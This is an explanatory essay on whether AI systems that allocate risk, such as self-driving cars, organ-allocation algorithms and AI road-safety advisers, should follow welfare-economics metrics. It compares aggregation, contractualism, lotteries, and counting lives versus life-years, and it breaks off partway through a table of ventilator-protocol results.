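# Whether AI systems should use metrics from welfare economics to allocate risk

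## What it means for an AI system to allocate risk

Risk allocation is any choice that changes how likely different people are to suffer harm. Governments, hospitals and engineers have long made such choices. Welfare economics, which ranks outcomes by how well off they leave everyone affected, offers several metrics for making them. Some count deaths, some count years of life, and others assign a monetary value to risk or give extra weight to people who are badly off. AI systems now make some of these choices and advise on others, so someone has to decide whether they should follow one of these metrics, and which one.

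When a driverless car overtakes a cyclist, leaving a wider gap makes it less likely to hit the cyclist but moves it towards oncoming traffic, where its passengers and other drivers bear more of the danger. This matters even when no crash is imminent. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, points out that lane position, following distance and the buffer around a pedestrian all carry some risk, and that once software sets them, any imbalance results in actual crashes. Goodall discusses a patent in which a car travelling between a large truck and a small car shifts towards the small car, presumably because that collision would be less severe. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and none of them would have agreed to this.

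Organ allocation involves the same kind of choice, made among named patients. In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, introduced a national scheme for the roughly half of donated livers that come from donors who died of a brain injury. An algorithm predicts each waiting adult's survival over five years with and without the transplant, and the liver goes first to the person with the largest difference. The health service had considered two other goals, treating the sickest first and choosing whoever would live longest afterwards. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the three goals "would each pick a different person". The service has since put the scheme under review.

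The third case is a public agency with a safety budget. California's transport department, Caltrans, has used a generative AI tool since November 2025 to find where pedestrians and cyclists face the most danger on its highways. California Department of Technology's *From Hours to Minutes* (2026) describes how the tool combines more than 30 datasets and drafts reports with suggested countermeasures. Its risk score includes equity indicators, so that spending depends on a community's vulnerability as well as its crash record. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom deploys first-in-the-nation GenAI technologies to improve efficiency in state government* (2025), the pilot used Gemini, Google's large language model, to rank possible safety interventions. Federal officials have gone further in one respect. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department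 of Transportation planned to use Gemini to draft its regulations, which cover such things as aircraft and gas pipelines.

### Weights without a stated rule

An AI system can allocate risk even if its designer prefers not to say whose safety counts for more. A self-driving car has to leave some amount of room when it passes a cyclist, a liver has to go to one patient rather than another, and safety money has to be spent on one stretch of road rather than another. A human driver decides how much room to leave each time, mostly by instinct, while software applies a programmer's decision on every trip, sometimes years after it was made.

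Giving everyone equal weight is also a choice about how to allocate risk. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, write social welfare as an average of people's benefits, each multiplied by a weight that the planner chooses. They show that the ordinary machine learning goal of getting as many predictions right as possible is already a welfare function, in which everyone has the same weight and gains the same amount from a correct prediction. In a diagnostic model trained that way, a missed heart attack counts the same as a missed sprain.

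A designer can also set weights, intentionally or not, by leaving some risks out of the calculation. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) reports that recent planning methods for automated vehicles compute risk only from the vehicle's own perspective, and so can produce driving that is safe for the car but disregards the safety of others. Such methods give zero weight to a danger to a cyclist that does not also endanger the car.

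Language models have priorities of this kind too. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) had four older models divide a hypothetical social budget for Spain and for Germany. On average, the models gave pensions about 15%, while real budgets give them 40% to 45%. The prompts mentioned housing shortages, which may explain part of what the models gave to housing. The *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) had 20 models hand out tasks to a simulated community, and most of them favoured total productivity even though this led to severe inequality.

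Agencies usually answer such worries with human review. Caltrans staff check every output, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) requires a qualified employee to validate any AI results that go into a final action document. Review of this sort should catch a wrong crash count. It is much less likely to catch a weight, because every site on a ranked list may be truly dangerous, and the reviewer sees nothing wrong with any of them. Published weights are easier to argue with. The US score for allocating donor lungs lists the share of points for each factor, and when the transplant network's board raised the share for efficient placement from 10% to 15% and cut all the others, patients and surgeons could object to the exact numbers, as the comments on HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* show. (HRSA is the federal agency that oversees the network.)

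### Identified and statistical lives

Suppose a programme lowers the risk of death for each of 10,000 people by 1 in 1,000. On average, ten fewer of them will die, but nobody will know which ten were saved. Economists say the programme saves ten statistical lives. A statistical life is one expected death averted by small risk reductions spread over many people. An identified life is the life of a particular person in known danger, such as a miner trapped underground.

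People treat preventing a statistical death very differently from rescuing someone in immediate danger. When Goodall wrote, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $9.4 million. Goodall notes that most people would not consult that figure before deciding whether to dig for trapped miners, and that it doesn't allow anyone to pay $9.4 million and then kill someone. Goodall suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely, instead of in proportion to the probability.

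One person facing certain death and 1,000 people who each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death both amount to one expected death. A proportional rule treats the two cases the same, while Goodall's rule would spend more on the single person. If the extra spending is large enough, the same money would have prevented several deaths elsewhere. People who die because a road lacked a guard rail are also particular individuals, though nobody knew who they would be when the budget was set. Still, there is some merit in the view that asking one person to bear the whole of a danger is worse than asking a thousand people to share it. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge a choice ex ante, by people's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by how their lives turn out.

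An AI system may face both kinds of case. A safety-budget adviser deals almost entirely with statistical lives. The liver algorithm ranks identified patients, but the committee that wrote its formula was choosing for people who mostly weren't ill yet. A self-driving car deals with statistical lives when it sets its usual gap from cyclists, but a second or two later it may have to respond to a particular child who has run into the road. A weight that seems reasonable for statistical lives may not be reasonable for identified people.

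### Forecasting a risk and valuing it

To act on a risk, a system needs an estimate of what will happen and a view of how bad it would be. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, keeps these apart with the standard model of decision under uncertainty. A car doesn't know which of several possible worlds it is in. In one, the pedestrian steps off the kerb; in another, the pedestrian waits. A credence function, *cr*, gives the probability of each world, and a utility function, *u*, gives the moral value of the outcome that an action would have there. The best-known rule is to pick the action with the highest value of

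Σ *cr*(ωᵢ) × *u*(xᵢ),

where ωᵢ is a possible world and xᵢ is the outcome of the action in that world.

Better sensors and more crash data improve the probability estimates, *cr*, but they don't settle the utilities, *u*. Goodall cites crash research in which a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A car designed to minimise deaths should therefore, other things equal, leave more room for the older person. Given the same probabilities, a car designed to minimise lost years of life should leave more room for the younger person whenever he or she has more than three times as many years ahead.

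Forecasts and value judgements are easy to mix up in practice. Goodall imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A car that maximises safety will always hit the one with the helmet, since that rider is more likely to survive, and many people would find this unfair. One remedy is to leave helmets out of the calculation, which deliberately makes the forecast less accurate for a moral reason. The liver scheme's forecast also contains a value judgement, because it compares survival over five years and so ignores any life a patient would gain after that.

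### The general form

Most of the metrics in use are versions of one formula. For each option, and for each person *i* whom it affects, multiply three numbers and add up the results:

**score = Σᵢ (change in risk)ᵢ × (size of the harm)ᵢ × (weight)ᵢ**

The change in risk is how much an option lowers a person's probability of harm, so it is negative if the option raises that probability. The size of the harm is how much the person would lose if the harm happened. The weight is a multiplier that depends on who the person is or how well off they are. The system picks the option with the highest score. Adding up gains and losses to different people to rank options is called aggregation. A formula that does this with everyone's well-being is a social welfare function, and its multipliers are welfare weights. The change in risk is a forecast, while the size of the harm and the weight vary between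 metrics.

| Metric | What it means | Size of the harm | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Each death averted counts once | 1 per death | 1 |
| Life-years | A life-year is one year of life gained by postponing a death | Years the person would lose | 1 |
| Quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) | A year of life times a health score, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death | Years × health score | 1 |
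| Equal-value life-years | A year of added life counts the same whatever the person's health or disability | Years, with no reduction for health | 1 |
| Value of a statistical life (VSL) | The money people trade for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut | A sum of money per death | 1 |
| Prioritarianism | A benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is | Well-being the person would lose | Higher for the worse off |

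A metric with a 1 in the last column can still favour some people over others. A health score of 0.6 reduces a disabled person's total by as much as a weight of 0.6 would, even if it is called a measure of harm. Designers also merge the two columns. An example in a Google patent, which Goodall reproduces, gives hitting a pedestrian a magnitude of 100,000 and being hit by a large truck a magnitude of 5,000. The figures are only illustrative, but they don't separate how severe the injury would be from who would be injured.

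Some rules don't fit the formula. Keeling describes an algorithm by the philosopher Derek Leben that finds the lowest chance of survival anyone has under each action, then picks the action for which that chance is highest, without adding anything up. The formula also leaves out how a harm comes about. In one of Keeling's cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and an automated car could save the crowd by ramming the motorcyclist. If all that counts is the number of deaths, the car must do it. Keeling thinks it may brake instead, because killing someone differs from allowing people to die. A designer who agrees would have to include that difference in the value of the outcome or add a separate constraint.

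### Three programmes and one budget

In a hypothetical example for comparing the metrics, an AI system can fund one of three safety programmes, each covering 10,000 people. Everyone covered by the third programme has been disabled from birth.

| Group | Age | Deaths averted | Years left to each person saved | Health score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 75 | 10 | 10 | 1 | $40,000 |
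| Younger | 35 | 5 | 45 | 1 | $120,000 |
| Disabled | 45 | 6 | 35 | 0.6 | $20,000 |

A system that counts lives uses only the column of deaths averted. In the older group, each person's risk falls by 10 in 10,000, and the size of the harm and the weight are both 1, so the sum over 10,000 people is 10. The disabled group scores 6 and the younger group 5, so the system funds the programme for older people.

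The other metrics, including a VSL that rises with income, change this order. A VSL set at the same amount for everybody keeps it, because all three scores are multiplied by the same number.

The same figures can be used to infer the weights behind a choice. If a system with no stated rule funded the younger group's programme, its choice would imply that a death in that group matters at least twice as much as one in the older group, and at least 1.2 times as much as one in the disabled group. This inference holds only if the system's forecasts match the table. A system that forecast 12 averted deaths from the younger group's programme could make the same choice while counting every life equally.

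## Whether harms to different people can be added up

The general formula and every metric in the table after it add gains and losses across people. A system that uses any of them will accept a large harm to one person if this spares enough other people a small one. Some philosophers think this is a mistake, at least in some cases. The best argument for adding up harms to different people is a theorem about risk.

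### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that anyone who accepts a few principles about risky choices must rank outcomes for society by a weighted sum of their value to individuals. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) explains the proof, which has two premises, with very little mathematics.

The first premise is that rankings of prospects obey the axioms of expected utility theory, both for each individual and for society. (A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities.) There are four axioms:

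- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, mixing the same chance of C into both does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.

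Anyone whose ranking obeys all four can give each outcome a number, its utility, and rank prospects by their average utility, weighted by probability.

The second premise is the ex ante Pareto principle. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. From these premises it follows that the value of an outcome for society is

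**V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ**

where *u* is each person's utility and *w* is a weight.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this for two people who like different fruit, and the same steps work for two patients, Ann and Bob. Let treatment be worth *a* to Ann and *b* to Bob, and let going untreated be worth 0 to each. Now compare two lotteries. In one, a coin decides whether both get treatment or neither does. In the other, a coin decides which one of them gets it. Ann has a half chance of treatment either way, and so does Bob, so by the Pareto principle the lotteries are equally good:

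½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(Ann only) + ½V(Bob only)

Setting V(neither) to 0 gives V(both) = V(Ann only) + V(Bob only). When the choice affects only Ann's treatment, Bob has no reason to care, so society's ranking must match Ann's. V(Ann only) is therefore a fixed multiple of *a*, and by the same reasoning V(Bob only) is a fixed multiple of *b*.

The step with the two coins is open to dispute. In the first lottery Ann and Bob win or lose together, while in the second exactly one of them loses, so someone who cares about equal outcomes might not consider the lotteries equally good. Some critics therefore accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but reject it when they are risky. However, Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if a group's ranking violates the principle only slightly, its utility function stays close to a weighted sum.

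The theorem doesn't determine the weights, since weights of 1 and 1 satisfy the premises and so do weights of 1 and 20. It also doesn't establish how to compare Ann's utility with Bob's, because the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary. Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that most people in the field have moved beyond such negative conclusions. Harsanyi answered that a rational and impartial person has to act as if making such comparisons, much as someone who places bets has to act as if assigning probabilities.

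The economist Amartya Sen objected that even if well-being is comparable between people, the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem may not measure it. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of 4.47, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have a total of 3.16, though total well-being is the same in both cases. (This is a prioritarian formula, which a later section covers.) So Harsanyi gives a designer a good reason to add something up, but showing that it should be life-years or QALYs takes a further argument. Surveys can't easily supply that argument. The person trade-off method asks how many people of one kind must be saved to equal saving one of another kind, and as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, this already assumes that benefits to different people add up.

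### Taurek's coin

The philosopher John Taurek rejected adding up harms to different people in his 1977 essay "Should the Numbers Count?". *Taurek, numbers and probabilities* (Lawlor 2006) sets out his main example, in which David needs the whole supply of a drug to survive and five other people need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin, giving everyone a 50% chance of survival. In his view, each of the six stands to lose only one life, so there is no person for whom five deaths are a greater loss than one. The coin toss saves three people on average, while giving the drug to the five would save five. Taurek would also toss a coin if there were fifty people on the other side, which would save about 24 fewer people on average than giving the drug to the fifty.

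Few people agree with Taurek. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, describes a survey about two lifeboats, one with a single occupant and one with five, in which only 2 of 109 members of the public chose to toss a coin. The coin toss's unpopularity doesn't refute Taurek's view. Savulescu's other argument is harder to answer because it relies only on what each person would want. If the six people didn't know which boat they were in, saving the larger number would give each of them a 5/6 chance of living, compared with 1/2 for a coin toss.

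### Justifying a choice to each person

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a less drastic way to avoid adding up harms. Under Scanlon's theory, contractualism, an act is right if it is allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Suikkanen (2019) explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that people may object to a principle only because of how it affects them personally, and may not combine their objections. Contractualists compare the strongest individual objection to each principle and adopt the principle for which that objection is weakest.

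Suppose someone who dies loses 40 years of life, and a mild headache makes one day a tenth worse. A system that adds up harms to different people would let one person die to spare 146,101 others a headache. Scanlon compares the death with each person's headache separately, so no number of headaches would justify letting the person die.

Unlike Taurek, Scanlon would save five people over one. He reasons that the one person's claim is as strong as that of any of the five, but each of the extra people could complain if their presence made no difference to the decision, so the larger number breaks the tie. But it's not obvious which extra claims may break a tie. In a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, a rescuer can save one person, or save another person and also cure a third person's sore throat. Adding up the benefits favours the second option. Bourguignon and Mossé (2025), in *How to count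 sore throats*, think the rescuer should toss a coin, because otherwise the first person loses a fair 50% chance of living for the sake of a sore throat.

Scanlon's theory has more trouble with harms that are serious but not quite as bad as death. If a hospital can either save one person's life or prevent a hundred people from going blind, the dying person has the strongest single objection, so the theory seems to require letting the hundred go blind. Suikkanen calls this result counterintuitive.

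### Limited aggregation

One response is to add up only the claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with them (Voorhoeve 2015, *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*). On this view, the strength of a person's claim depends on how much they stand to gain and how badly off they would otherwise be. The decision-maker satisfies the group of claims with the largest total strength.

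Voorhoeve decides which claims count by asking what people may do for themselves. Someone may use their own money to prevent their own paraplegia, even if the same money could save a stranger's life, but may not do so to prevent a headache. So enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people in which 64% agreed with both conclusions, 31% would save the life in both cases, and 4% thought that enough of either harm could outweigh a death. Most respondents were philosophers or philosophy students, and Voorhoeve does not treat them as representative.

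The view is hard to apply to groups whose members face harms of different severity. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin 2017) assumes that ten severe impairments outweigh a death, ten mild impairments outweigh a severe one, and mild impairments don't count against a death. Scores of 9.5 for a death, 1 for a severe impairment and 0.11 for a mild one fit these assumptions. If group A is one person facing death and group B is ten people facing severe impairment, B wins by 10 to 9.5. If ten people facing mild impairment are then added to each group, those in A count because they are compared with severe impairments, but those in B don't because they are compared with a death. A now wins by 10.6 to 10, even though the same harms were added to both groups.

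Tomlin's other reading compares every claim with the strongest one anywhere in the decision. That fixes this case but creates a different problem. Suppose a system makes two separate choices. It prevents ten severe impairments instead of one death (10 against 9.5), and ten mild impairments instead of one severe one (1.1 against 1). If it had to choose between the two packages instead, the mild impairments would no longer count, and preventing the death and the one severe impairment would win by 10.5 to 10. The philosopher Joe Horton has used reversals like this to argue that limited aggregation faces a fatal dilemma, which *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* disputes. In practice, a programme that approves packages of treatment once a day could reach different decisions from one that approves each treatment separately, whereas a simple sum would give the same result either way.

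### Lotteries for equal claims

Suppose Ann and Bob need a liver equally, but only one is available. Giving it to either scores 1, and tossing a coin also scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. On Harsanyi's premises all three options are equally good, so a system may give the liver to Ann every time, perhaps because her name comes first in the file. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives Bob a chance. He therefore rejected the Independence axiom for society's ranking, since it implies that tossing a coin between two equally good options can't be better than choosing either one.

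Defenders of the axioms can reply that "Ann gets the liver after a fair draw" and "Ann gets the liver because of her name" are different outcomes, and Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough to allow this. This reply preserves the axioms, but the value of an outcome then depends on more than each patient's health, so the theorem no longer supports adding up health alone. Diamond's view also has a problem, because it seems to give a reason to toss the coin again after it lands in Ann's favour, since giving her the liver then leaves Bob with no chance. To avoid this, a system has to count the chance Bob has already had.

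Exact ties are rare when a model scores patients to several decimal places. The philosopher John Broome argues that if equal claims call for equal chances, it's implausible that a slightly weaker claim should get no chance. He proposes a lottery in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim, and *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) builds on this idea. Suppose a model predicts that a liver would give one patient 3.1 extra years and another 3.0, and that these figures measure the strength of their claims. A weighted lottery gives them chances of 51% and 49%, and loses about 18 days of life on average compared with always choosing the patient who would gain more. With predictions of 4 years and 1 year, the chances are 80% and 20%, and the average loss rises to more than seven months. The case for a lottery is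 therefore strongest where the difference between patients is smaller than the model's likely error. Somebody has to set the odds deliberately, so a language model that happens to choose at random between patients doesn't count as a fair lottery.

A fair chance and a fair result don't always conflict. Igarashi and Oh (2026), in *Fair Division of Lotteries*, study how to divide items whose value nobody knows until later. They prove that in some two-person cases, a division that leaves neither person envious beforehand also has the best chance of leaving neither envious afterwards.

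### The same small risk, before and after

Contractualists disagree about whether people should make their objections ex ante or ex post. Ex ante contractualists discount a possible harm by its improbability, while ex post contractualists count it in full for whoever ends up suffering it. Scanlon started with the ex post view and, as Suikkanen notes, later endorsed the ex ante one.

Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, compares the two using an example by the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines. The first saves them all but paralyses one leg of each child. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. The third cures 999,000 children and is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whose names are known. Rüger scores full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. In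 the table, a complaint is how far a child falls short of full health.

| | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total well-being (expected) | 8 million | 9.99 million | 9.99 million |
| Strongest complaint, ex ante | 2 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Strongest complaint, ex post | 2 | 10 | 10 |

A system that adds up well-being is indifferent between the second and third vaccines. An ex ante contractualist picks the second, as would a parent thinking only of their own child. An ex post contractualist picks the first, because the second is practically certain to kill someone. Critics say the same reasoning would forbid aviation and bridge building.

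The ex ante view depends heavily on what the decision-maker knows. In another of Rüger's cases, a villain will either kill one of 26 hostages or disfigure the other 25, which would lower each one's welfare from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see who would die, that person has by far the strongest complaint. If the hostages are in opaque boxes, each expects to lose 0.38 from the killing (10 ÷ 26) and 0.48 from the disfigurement (0.5 × 25 ÷ 26), so an ex ante contractualist lets the villain kill. Rüger can't see why the opacity of the boxes should matter. This is an especially serious problem for AI systems, since a better forecast can reveal who the victim will be, which would change the right choice on this view even though the harms stayed the same.

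When a system makes millions of low-risk choices, there is a further question of how many to judge together. Suppose passing a cyclist more closely saves a car's only passenger five seconds but adds a one-in-a-billion risk of killing the cyclist, who would lose 40 years of life. The cyclist's expected loss is about 1.3 seconds of life. If a second of delay is as bad as a second of lost life, both an ex ante contractualist and a system that adds up losses would allow the closer pass.

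A fleet that made this closer pass ten billion times a year would kill about ten cyclists. An ex post contractualist would forbid it, because no passenger's delay compares with a death. Adding still favours the closer pass, since it saves almost 1,600 years of delay and the deaths take away 400 years of life. But an ex ante contractualist who looks at a whole year might switch to forbidding it. A regular cyclist whom cars pass 2,000 times a year has an expected loss of 42 minutes of life, while a passenger who overtakes 100 cyclists would be delayed by about 8 minutes without the closer passes. A single overtake doesn't show that the risk is concentrated on a small number of people while the delay is spread over many.

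In the example of the three safety programmes, each group has 10,000 people, so comparing individuals' expected gains gives the same order as comparing the groups' totals. The two orders can differ when the groups differ in size. Suppose a public agency can either cut the risk of death by 1 in 100 for 1,000 people, preventing ten deaths, or cut it by 1 in 10,000 for a million people, preventing a hundred. An ex ante contractualist would choose the first option because it gives each person it helps a larger expected gain. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that this view captures many people's intuitions about such cases, but may not fit all of them. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why the victims of a useful but risky practice should receive compensation.

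### An algorithm that recognises everyone's interests

In *Recognize Everyone's Interests* (*Business Ethics Quarterly*, 2020), Tobey Scharding tries to turn respect for persons into a rule for driverless cars. Scharding compares four rules for crashes in which somebody will die whatever the car does: kill fewer people, protect the passengers, show equal concern for everyone's survival, or recognise everyone's interests. Scharding thinks that killing one person to spare five on the basis of numbers alone ignores the one person's interests, and proposes dividing the risk proportionally among everyone exposed to it, so that the car will "probably (but not automatically)" kill fewer people.

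With one person on one side and five on the other, the natural way to do this is to spare the five with probability 5/6 and the one with probability 1/6. On average 1.67 people die, compared with 1 if the car always spares the larger group and 3 if it tosses a fair coin.

The strongest reply is that the proportional rule is worse for everyone before they know which person they will be. Someone equally likely to be any of the six has an 83% chance of surviving if the car always spares the five, but a 72% chance under the proportional rule. This is Savulescu's lifeboat argument applied to roads. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues similarly that everyone would be safer in the long run if cars minimised harm instead of always protecting their occupants. A buyer who respected both their own interests and other people's would seem to have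 good reason to want the car that kills fewer people.

However, the reply assumes that everyone is equally likely to be in the smaller group. People who mostly walk or cycle alone will often be the single person, while bus passengers will almost never be. For someone who is always alone, the proportional rule raises the chance of surviving such a crash from 0 to 1 in 6. Scharding's proposal is much more attractive where the same people keep losing than where everyone shares the danger equally. Designers could use crash data to check which is the case.

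### What a refusal to aggregate would require

A system that didn't add up harms would have to find the person with the strongest objection to each option, and choose the option whose strongest objection is weakest. *Bounded Morality* (2026) presents, in code-like form, a contractualist rule that totals each person's welfare over time, discounting later welfare, and maximises the lowest total. This is close to Scanlon's view but differs from it because the worst-off person doesn't always have the most to lose. If one option would raise a badly off patient's welfare from 2 to 3, and the other would stop a healthy patient's from falling from 9 to 4, the rule favours the first patient even though the second has a much stronger complaint.

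Either version needs forecasts for individuals, whereas adding up harms can be done with totals. A road agency would have to estimate the risk to each person who uses a site, instead of ranking sites by number of crashes. To treat regular cyclists fairly, it would also need a record of the risk each has already borne, which would mean tracking people's movements. Designers would have to decide in advance whether to judge risks ex ante or ex post, and which choices to judge together. When claims are equal or nearly equal, the system would need a lottery with published odds, and a log so that the losers could check the draw.

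The people affected would also need some say in the principles, since the result is meant to be one that each of them could accept. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue for something like this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They would have the people concerned agree on norms for each kind of system, whereas common methods of training AI on human preferences combine many people's preferences into one target.

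*Bounded Morality* suggests that contractualist methods suit small-scale, high-stakes decisions, where there is time to consider in depth how a few people would be affected. A transplant service could do that for the few patients who match a particular liver. A self-driving car approaching a junction has a fraction of a second and can't identify most of the people around it, so its designers would have to compare kinds of road user beforehand instead of individuals.

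## Counting lives or counting life-years

A designer who is willing to add up harms still has to choose a measure, and the two simplest are deaths averted and years of life gained. For the three safety programmes, life-years gained equal deaths averted multiplied by the years each person saved has left to live.

| Group | Lives | Years left to each person saved | Life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10 | 10 | 100 |
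| Younger | 5 | 45 | 225 |
| Disabled | 6 | 35 | 210 |

Counting lives ranks the older group first and the younger group last, and counting life-years reverses the order. The programme for older people would have to avert 23 deaths instead of ten to rank first by life-years.

### Whether each life counts for one

In *QALYfying the value of life*, the philosopher John Harris (1987) defends counting lives: "Each life counts for one and that is why more count for more." Suppose a health service can treat either six people, who would each live one more year, or George, who would live seven more. Counting life-years favours George by seven to six. Harris accepts that anybody would rather have seven years than one, but denies that the six have therefore agreed to let George go first. He argues that when people die the loss is mainly their own, and all seven want to go on living. In his view, a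 state that owes its citizens equal concern may not choose between them by life expectancy, just as it may not choose by race or gender.

Two years earlier, in *The Value of Life*, Harris (1985) had given a reason for treating the losses as equal. People rarely know when they will die, so each stands to lose the rest of their life, and a 70-year-old may value that as much as a 17-year-old does. Harris imagines rescuers who can save only twenty students from a fire in a lecture theatre, and thinks it would be invidious for the rescuers to shout "youngest first!"

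In *Against "Saving Lives"*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2015) starts from Harris's concession that nobody can do more than postpone a death. In his example, Alice, Brian and Cody will all die without a drug, and there is only enough for Alice alone or for both of the others. With the drug, Alice would live twenty more years, while Brian and Cody, who have cancer, would live five more each. Under Harris's rule, Brian and Cody get the drug. Chappell would give it to Alice, because she stands to lose more than the other two combined. Treating Brian's five years as equal to Alice's twenty gives each of his years four times the weight of one of hers.

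Chappell thinks Harris has confused how much a person matters with how much a treatment would benefit them. Both cite an example by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which one child is dying of a disease that only makes the other uncomfortable. A parent who tosses a coin for the last dose of medicine does not show the children equal concern. Chappell applies the same reasoning to two patients who would both die without treatment, one of whom would lose many more years of life.

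Chappell has the stronger argument. Harris allows that a few extra hours or days may not be worth having, so the length of an extension matters at some point, and it is hard to see why it should stop mattering beyond that point. Refusing to add up losses across people wouldn't help Harris either. If years measure a person's loss, George has a stronger complaint than any of the six, so Scanlon's method would also favor saving him. Harris could instead measure loss by how much someone wants to live, but then a patient who badly wants another month would have as strong a claim as one who could live for decades.

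### Whether every year is worth the same

Counting life-years also has awkward results. Harris compares a drug that would give 1,000 cancer patients ten more years each with one that would give 120,000 patients one more month each. Each drug adds 10,000 life-years. If the second drug reached another 1,000 patients, it would be ahead on life-years as well as on the number of patients helped, but Harris thinks most of us would still rather fund the first. The count also has to leave out people who don't yet exist, because otherwise the best use of a health budget would be to increase the population.

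Chappell argues that time is valuable for what people can do with it. One extra second for each of a billion people adds up to more than 30 years but does nobody any good. Giving six people five more years each seems better than giving five people six more years each, although both total 30 years. Five years can transform a life that would otherwise end now, and a sixth adds less. A few months can also be worth a lot to someone who faces death unexpectedly and needs to settle their affairs. A plain count of life-years therefore only approximates the value of the time gained. A designer could ignore very short gains or give the first few years more weight than later ones, but would have to decide how much more.

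### Fair innings

Some people would save a 20-year-old before a 70-year-old because the 70-year-old has already had fifty more years of life, regardless of how long either would live afterwards. Harris calls this the fair innings argument, after a batter's turn in cricket. In Harris's version, everyone should have an equal chance of reaching some reasonable age, such as 70. Any years after that are a bonus, which people may have to give up when someone younger needs the same treatment.

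The economist Alan Williams, who helped develop the QALY, replied to Harris in 1987 that a given improvement in health is worth the same whoever gets it. In *Intergenerational Equity* (1997), he explored the opposing feeling that anyone who misses a normal span of health has been cheated, while anyone who exceeds it is "living on borrowed time".

An example can separate the fair innings argument from the argument for maximising life-years only if both patients would gain the same amount. *Fair Innings*, by Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2025), uses one from the philosopher Greg Bognar, in which a single dose of a drug would give ten healthy years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. Either choice counts as one life and ten life-years, so neither measure gives a reason to choose between them. The fair innings argument favours the 20-year-old, as did about half of the French adults in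 the paper's survey.

Adler and colleagues express the idea with a function *g* that rises more and more slowly as a person's lifetime total grows. If every year of life is equally good, giving Δ more years to someone of age *a* is worth

*g*(*a* + Δ) − *g*(*a*).

Suppose *g* is the square root. Ten more years are then worth √30 − √20 = 1.01 for the younger patient and √80 − √70 = 0.58 for the older one. Five and a half more years for the younger patient would be worth as much as ten for the older one.

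Savulescu describes a case in which a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old would each gain 20 years. The square-root formula favours the 35-year-old, but under Harris's threshold they have equal claims because neither has reached 70. Harris sees that this position is unstable. A 30-year-old competing with a 40-year-old can say that 40 looks like a fair innings to her, and the same argument works at any age.

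A system that strictly applied the threshold of 70 would rank the three safety programmes differently again. The people in the older group are 75 and have already passed it. The disabled group's programme gives six people the chance to reach 70 and the younger group's gives five, so the system would fund the disabled group's programme, which ranks second by both lives and life-years saved.

Age is only a rough guide to how much good someone has had in life. Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, points out that a 34-year-old may already have had a better life than some people of 70, partly because of injustices of race, class, gender and disability. Davies concludes that fairness can't justify giving old people the lowest priority, though it might justify putting children first, since anyone who dies in childhood is among the worst off.

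### How often the two counts conflict

Whether to count lives or life-years matters less if the same policy usually does best on both measures. Herington, Shand and colleagues tested this for ventilators in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (2024), using the records of 3,707 adult admissions to a hospital system in Rochester, New York, between April 2020 and May 2021. They compared a lottery with five protocols for ranking patients in a shortage. Four of the protocols use the SOFA score, which measures how badly a patient's organs are failing.

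In the simulation, the researchers drew patients at random, paired them, and gave one ventilator per pair to the patient the protocol ranked higher. Patients who got a ventilator lived or died as their records showed, and the researchers assumed that everyone else died. The table shows average gains over the lottery across 1,000 runs.

| Protocol | How it ranks patients | Extra lives per 1,000 patients | Extra life-years per 1,000 patients |
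|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Ten-year age bands | 29.1 | 3,419 |
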